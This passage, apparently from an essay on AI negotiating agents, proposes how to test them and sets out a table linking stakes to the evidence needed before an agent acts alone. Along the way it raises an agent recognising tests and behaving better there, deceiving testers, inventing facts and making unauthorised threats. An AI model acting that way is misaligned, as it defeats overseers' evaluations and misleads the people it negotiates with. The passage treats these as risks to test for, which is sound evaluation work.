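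A simpler check is to run the same bicycle sale in several forms, from an obvious exercise to one with a real listing, a messy chat history and a working payment system. If the agent lies less in the obvious exercise, testers shouldn't rely on that exercise. Consistent behavior across all the forms is mildly reassuring, though the agent might have recognized every one as a test. For a $70 purchase, deliberate deception of the testers is probably a smaller worry than the ordinary differences between made-up sellers and real ones. In a military negotiation, a model would have more to conceal from testers, and its developers would have fewer chances to test it in real negotiations.

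### What the results should allow

The stakes should determine how much evidence of reliability an agent needs before it may act alone. If an agent has a 1% chance of wasting a $70 payment, the buyer loses 70 cents on average, which may be a fair price for not having to haggle. For a $20,000 car, the same chance means an average loss of $200, and lowering it to 0.1% would reduce that loss to $20.

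The thresholds in this table are a proposal and don't come from any existing standard. A serious failure here means the agent breaks a limit, invents a fact, reveals a protected secret, makes an unauthorized threat, or fails to ask when it should.

| Stakes | What the agent may do | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Small and reversible, such as a bicycle from a shop that accepts returns | Close deals alone, under a spending cap in ordinary code | No serious failure in 300 independent runs |
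| Large but recoverable, such as a car or a supply contract | Negotiate alone, with a person approving terms that code copies from the record | None in 3,000 independent runs, no reliable attack after a determined search, and a supervised trial on real deals |
| Hard to undo, such as giving up a legal claim | Suggest offers and draft messages for a person to send | The same, plus proof that the people who check the drafts notice planted errors |
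| Lives at stake, such as a ceasefire | Help people prepare, with no authority to offer, accept or threaten | No test result now available would justify more |

The last row is strict because testing can't show that disasters are rare enough. Showing that an agent causes a disaster in fewer than one negotiation in a million would take about three million independent runs without a disaster, and nobody could write three million realistic ceasefire talks. Governments would also have good reason to keep the details of real talks secret.

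Some results should stop a release whatever the stakes. If testers find a trick that reliably works against the agent, the developer should fix the weakness before release, however low the average failure rate is. The developer should also fix an agent that regularly invents facts, because a buyer can accept the risk of a poor price for himself but can't accept the risk of fraud for the seller.

The number of sales an agent handles also matters. At a failure rate of 1%, a person who buys three bicycles in his life will probably never have a problem, but a company whose agent handles a million sales a year should expect 10,000 failures. The company should have to meet a stricter standard than the stakes of each sale would suggest.

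A pass should apply only to the version tested, including its instructions and tools. When the developer changes the model, testers must rerun at least part of the test. Real negotiations can provide evidence that simulations cannot, so a company could start with a few hundred customers, have people check a random sample of the records, and raise the spending cap only if the agent behaves as it did in the tests. The sample should include sales that fell through, and the company should ask some of the sellers how the agent treated them.
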